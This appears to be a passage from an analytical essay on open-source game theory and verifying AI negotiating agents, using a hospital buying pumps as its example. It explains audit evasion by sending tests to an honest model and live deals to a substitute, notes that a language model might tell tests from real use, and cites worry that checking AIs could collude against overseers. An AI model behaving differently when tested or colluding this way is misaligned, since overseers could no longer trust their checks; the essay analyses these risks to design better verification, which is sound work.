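The argument works only because the computer runs the same files that it compared. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) makes the same assumption by giving every agent "a valid copy" of its own source code to show to others. The paper's agents don't need identical source code to cooperate. One kind of agent cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two agents of this kind cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other.

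Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. They prefer programs that simulate each other. The simplest, which Caspar Oesterheld designed, cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright. A program that always defected against one of them would earn 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4ε on average. This is no more than the 3 it would earn by cooperating, as long as ε is at most one half.

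A hospital that tests its own copy of an open-weight agent does something similar, but it simulates the agent the pump maker disclosed, which may not be the one that handles the order.

### What each program learns about the other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that programs can read each other completely. It uses a transparency map, τ, to describe what one program learns about another. If the pump maker submits program π, the hospital's program receives τ(π), a list of probabilities for the programs the pump maker might have submitted.

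If the map always puts all the probability on the true program, the result is Tennenholtz's game. If it gives the same list whatever the pump maker submits, the hospital learns nothing and the game is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Most real checks fall between these two cases. For example, a hospital that could verify only the prompt would receive the same list for every agent with that prompt, whatever its weights.

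A player with a choice of look-alike programs can exploit what the map leaves out. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program π it might submit, every list μ its program might receive, and every action x, there is a program ρ such that:

1. τ(ρ) = τ(π), so the other player's program learns exactly the same thing about ρ as about π.
2. ρ plays x when it receives μ.

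Their Theorem 2.11 states that if both players can deviate undetectably, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In a pure Nash equilibrium, neither player chooses at random, and neither would gain by changing only its own action. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, mutual defection.

If there were an equilibrium in which both companies cooperated, the pump maker could replace its agent with one that looks the same but defects. The hospital's program would receive the same information, so it would still pay. The pump maker would earn 5 instead of 3, so the original pair wasn't an equilibrium. Conversely, every pure Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium outcome, because the players can submit programs that always play its actions.

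An appendix proves a version of this result for the case where only one player has undetectable deviations. If that player is the pump maker, its action in any pure equilibrium must still be its best reply to the hospital's action, and in this game the best reply is always to defect. The hospital would then earn 0 by cooperating and at least 1 by always defecting, so it defects too. The hospital therefore can't save the deal by making its own agent perfectly transparent.

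Under this definition, such deviations require every group of programs that look alike to contain at least one program for each action, so in the prisoner's dilemma each group needs at least two members. A digest that covers everything the agent runs on rules these deviations out, because it puts every program in a group of its own. The hospital can use such a digest without understanding the secret weights, by refusing every digest except that of a program whose behaviour it has already tested. This is Tennenholtz's rule with a digest in place of the program's text.

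Testing can't distinguish programs as finely. Duclaux and colleagues note that if a player sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the other player can deviate on any other input without being detected. Tests can then deter cheating only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test. Cooper and colleagues' design meets this condition because a program in it can't detect whether it is being simulated. A language model might be able to detect a test, and its operator usually can.

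### How much transparency is enough

Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency by running experiments in which eight short programs played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The programs included one that always cooperates, one that always defects, the proof-searching agent of Critch and colleagues, and one that copies what its opponent does against an unconditional cooperator.

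Each program received a list of probabilities concentrated on programs similar to its actual opponent. In one set of experiments, two programs counted as similar if they acted alike against most opponents, and in the other, if a few edits could turn one's code into the other's. A program cooperated if the opponents it would cooperate with had a total probability of at least α, which the researchers call its caution.

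They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes:

t = 1 − H(B | S) / log₂ N

where N is the number of programs and H(B | S) is the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the opponent B after the signal S. With eight programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits. A signal that leaves 1.5 bits, roughly as if it had narrowed eight candidates to three, has a transparency of 0.5.

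For each level of caution, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a certain transparency and remained one at every higher level.

| Caution | Threshold when similarity means behaviour | Threshold when similarity means code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at the threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural signals, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48.

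Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold. Below it, they ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the simulations are the main reason to expect cooperation when both outcomes are possible.

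Treating 0.48 as a target for audits would be a mistake. The outcomes of some match-ups between the programs depend on an open question about proof length. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer, and under the opposite one, full cooperation still appears at high transparency but without a single threshold. More importantly for the hospital, the signals in these experiments are fixed in advance, and nobody designs a program to exploit what the signals leave out.

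The hospital has most reason to fear an agent that behaves well with everyone else and cheats in one deal. In a separate experiment, the researchers added two programs that cooperate with everyone except one particular opponent, and 97.5% of populations still reached full cooperation. That experiment used full transparency, and they tested partial transparency only with the original eight programs.

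Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation as a danger because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might instead collude against the people overseeing them. A simpler case is the pump market, where a method that lets the hospital trust the pump maker's agent could also let two pump makers' agents keep to a secret agreement on prices.

### How reliable the check has to be

Real checks are also sometimes wrong. A simple calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows how many errors the hospital and the pump maker could tolerate with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

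Each agent cooperates if the other passes its check. An honest agent fails the check with probability a, and a swapped-in agent that always defects passes with probability b. The two checks are independent. If both companies run honest agents, the pump maker faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome of the checks | Probability | Pump maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents pass | (1 − a)² | 3 |
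| Only the hospital's agent fails | a(1 − a) | 5 |
| Only the pump maker's agent fails | a(1 − a) | 0 |
| Both fail | a² | 1 |

The average is 3 − a − a². If the pump maker swaps in the defector, it earns 5 when the defector passes and 1 when it doesn't, or 1 + 4b on average. Honesty therefore pays when

b ≤ (2 − a − a²) / 4

| False accusation rate, a | Honest payoff | Highest b that supports cooperation |
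|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 2.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.67 | 1.88 | 0.22 |

These limits are surprisingly loose. A check that wrongly fails 5% of honest agents can miss almost half of the swaps and still support cooperation. The last row uses the rate at which Model Equality Testing failed honest models in Wang and colleagues' experiment with added system prompts. Cooperation can survive even at that rate, but false alarms end most of the honest companies' deals, so these companies lose more than half of what they would gain over mutual defection.

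The limit on b falls as cheating becomes more profitable, so a check that is adequate for a routine order may be too weak for one where cheating would earn much more. With no false accusations, b can be at most (3 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. If selling to another bidder earned the pump maker 21 instead of 5, the limit would be 2/20, or 0.1.

On error rates alone, the best behavioural tests would easily qualify, since *CertClaim*'s method missed only about 3% of substitutes.

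But suppose the provider sends audits to the real model and live play to the substitute. The substitute then passes exactly as often as an honest agent, so b = 1 − a. With a = 0.05, b is 0.95, and the swap earns 4.8 against 2.95 for honesty. A more accurate test wouldn't help. The swap's advantage is

(5 − 4a) − (3 − a − a²) = (1 − a)(2 − a)

which is positive for every a below 1. This is an undetectable deviation, and it has the effect that Theorem 2.11 predicts.

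A provider may recognise only some audits. Miao and colleagues expect this of relays that adapt to testing, which would leave the evidence of substitution in just a few of the questions. If the provider recognises a share r of audits, and b₀ is the pass rate of the substitute in the others, then

b = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b₀

With a = 0.05 and b₀ = 0.03, cooperation continues until r reaches about one half. Making audits look like ordinary work can therefore matter more than making the statistical tests more sensitive.

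However, the pump maker can cheat more easily by recognising the order it wants to cheat on than by recognising tests. It can run the honest agent all year, pass every audit, and switch agents for the $3 million order.

### Earlier samples or the move itself

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists code that someone can modify after inspection among the difficulties for program equilibrium. For each kind of evidence, the hospital should therefore ask whether it covers the message the money depends on, and whether the pump maker can change the agent after the check.

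| Evidence | Does it cover the decisive message? | Can the operator change the agent after the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests of an endpoint | No, only earlier answers | Yes |
| Published prompt, or the model's own quotation of it | No | Yes |
| Hardware report obtained on connecting | Only if something ties the message to that machine | Yes, if it can load a new prompt or weights without changing the measurement |
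| Rerun of a reply with committed input and seed | Yes | Not for that reply |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole reply | Yes | Not for that reply |
| Hardware signature over model, prompt and reply | Yes | Not for that reply |
| Notary's proof or provider's receipt | Request and reply, but not the weights | Not for that reply, though the provider chooses the weights |
| Attested guardrail | Yes, for the rule that it enforces | The agent can change, but the guardrail can't |

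The first two rows can't support cooperation in a one-shot game against an operator willing to switch. They are more useful against a provider that treats all its customers alike, because such a provider has no special plan for the hospital's order.

Behavioural evidence can come from the conversation itself instead of earlier samples. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes LINEUP, which sends no special questions and compares each turn of the conversation with several answers from the official model. With four official answers for each of four turns, the better way of combining the results detected 82% of substitutes for closed models. The corresponding b of 0.18 would support cooperation even in the last row of the payoff example.

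That figure depends on the substitution lasting several turns. An honest answer is the most unusual of five 20% of the time by chance, so one odd turn is weak evidence of substitution. A pump maker that used another model only for the decisive message would probably go undetected.

Reruns, proofs and signatures on the decisive message make b very small, provided nobody has broken the hardware. The hospital must receive the evidence before it pays. Solberg's proof system took about a minute and a half for a long reply, which is fast enough for a large order. An audit a month later is too late to affect the hospital's decision, and it can deter cheating only if the pump maker has something to lose.

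Suppose a later audit catches the swap with probability d, and the pump maker pays a penalty K if caught. Its expected payoff from the swap is then 1 + 4b − dK. With b = 0.95 and a = 0.05, honesty gives it at least as high an expected payoff if dK is at least 1.85. If one point of payoff is worth $100,000, a penalty of $185,000 is enough when an auditor reruns every decisive reply (d = 1). If the auditor reruns only one in ten (d = 0.1), the penalty has to be $1.85 million. The calculation assumes the later audit never blames an honest company.

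A contract could set that penalty, or it could come from damage to the pump maker's reputation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes reputation as an asset that a player can put up as collateral. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals has far more reputation to lose than a newly registered company with one customer.

Even perfect evidence about a message may not cover the act that matters. The pump maker's agent could send a verified message on Monday accepting the hospital's offer of $3 million. The hospital pays, and on Tuesday a different agent cancels the order. Monday's verification was correct, but it gave the hospital no evidence about what would happen to the order on Tuesday.

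### Trusted hardware as a commitment device

The hospital can be safe on Tuesday only if the pump maker commits itself on Monday. A commitment device restricts a player's own later choices in a way others can rely on. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* lists hardware as one such device, along with reputation, contracts and delegation to a trusted authority.

For the pump order, a program on trusted hardware could hold the only key that can release or cancel the reserved stock. The hospital would check the program's measurement and then send its money to an account the program controls. Once the money arrived, the program would release the pumps and the payment together. The pump maker could replace its negotiating agent the next day without affecting the order.

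Such a device works only if the pump maker cannot bypass it. If a warehouse manager can sell the same pumps to somebody else, the key is useless. The program must also block updates until the deal is finished, because a new version could add a cancellation rule. The pump maker must not gain by unplugging the machine, so the money has to return to the hospital if the deal isn't finished by a deadline.

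For a single large order, a bank's escrow account would offer much the same protection, and most companies would probably find it easier to trust. The hardware becomes more attractive when agents make many small deals, or when a deal involves information that neither side wants to show a bank.

In *NDAI*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) analyse a deal over such information. An inventor has to reveal an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor can then use the idea without paying. In their model, the inventor therefore reveals nothing. They propose that both sides send AI agents into trusted hardware, where the inventor's agent explains the idea and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the hardware releases the idea and the payment together. If either declines, or an agreed time runs out, it deletes everything.

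The inventor's share of the value is (1 + α₀)/2, where α₀ is the fraction the inventor could earn alone. For an idea worth $100,000 with the investor and $40,000 without, the price would be $70,000.

Stephenson and colleagues don't assume that the hardware is unbreakable. They suggest splitting the secret among machines from different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance that someone detects a given breach and C is the penalty, the arrangement is safe for secrets worth up to

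Φ = kC [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

The inequality just before this formula in the paper uses a different chance of detection, but the formula makes sense if one detected breach exposes all the colluders. With three providers, a 50% chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of $1 million, Φ is $21 million. By contrast, if the pump maker owns the only machine and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed $38 million to protect a $2 million order. Splitting a secret among several machines doesn't help if one company owns them all.

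The model also allows for agents that make mistakes. In it, a spending cap for the buyer's agent and a minimum price for the seller's agent preserve most of the gains. The hospital should set such a cap whatever else it verifies, because an agent with the right weights and prompt can still agree to a bad price.

The pump maker also has good reason not to let the hospital's agent read its prompt, which may contain the lowest price the company will accept. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study devices that reveal private information only to a player whose own device meets an agreed condition.

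DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also discover a weak point, which the rival could then attack. The country can safely let them in only if the rival has already committed not to exploit what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices that make disclosure conditional on such a commitment can support any efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it.

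The proof assumes that players can't disclose false information and can make credible commitments. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton called these abilities "inaccessible to current systems". Attested programs now partly provide them. The two companies could run a program that reads the pump maker's prompt, confirms that it contains no rule for cancelling orders, and reports only that result to the hospital. If the hospital's own agent had to read the prompt, it could do so inside hardware that deletes what the agent learned if the talks fail. Schlegel and Sun study this kind of commitment to forget.

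All these designs require trusting whoever vouches for the commitment. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) warns that a mediator and some of the agents may have an incentive to collude and supply false proofs. In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras uses Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify a wrapper through which agents make binding declarations that they will cooperate or defect. The proof explicitly assumes a trusted source that reports the declarations truthfully, and Ondras only sketches how hardware attestation might provide one.

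The proof also covers an easier problem than the hospital's, because it applies to games with payoffs ordered like a stag hunt's, in which a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too. The payoff table would describe such a game if the 5 were a 2, because cheating a cooperative partner would then earn less than 3. A player would defect only for fear that the other side might, and a trustworthy declaration can remove that fear. In the prisoner's dilemma, the pump maker would still prefer to cheat even after the hospital proved it would pay.
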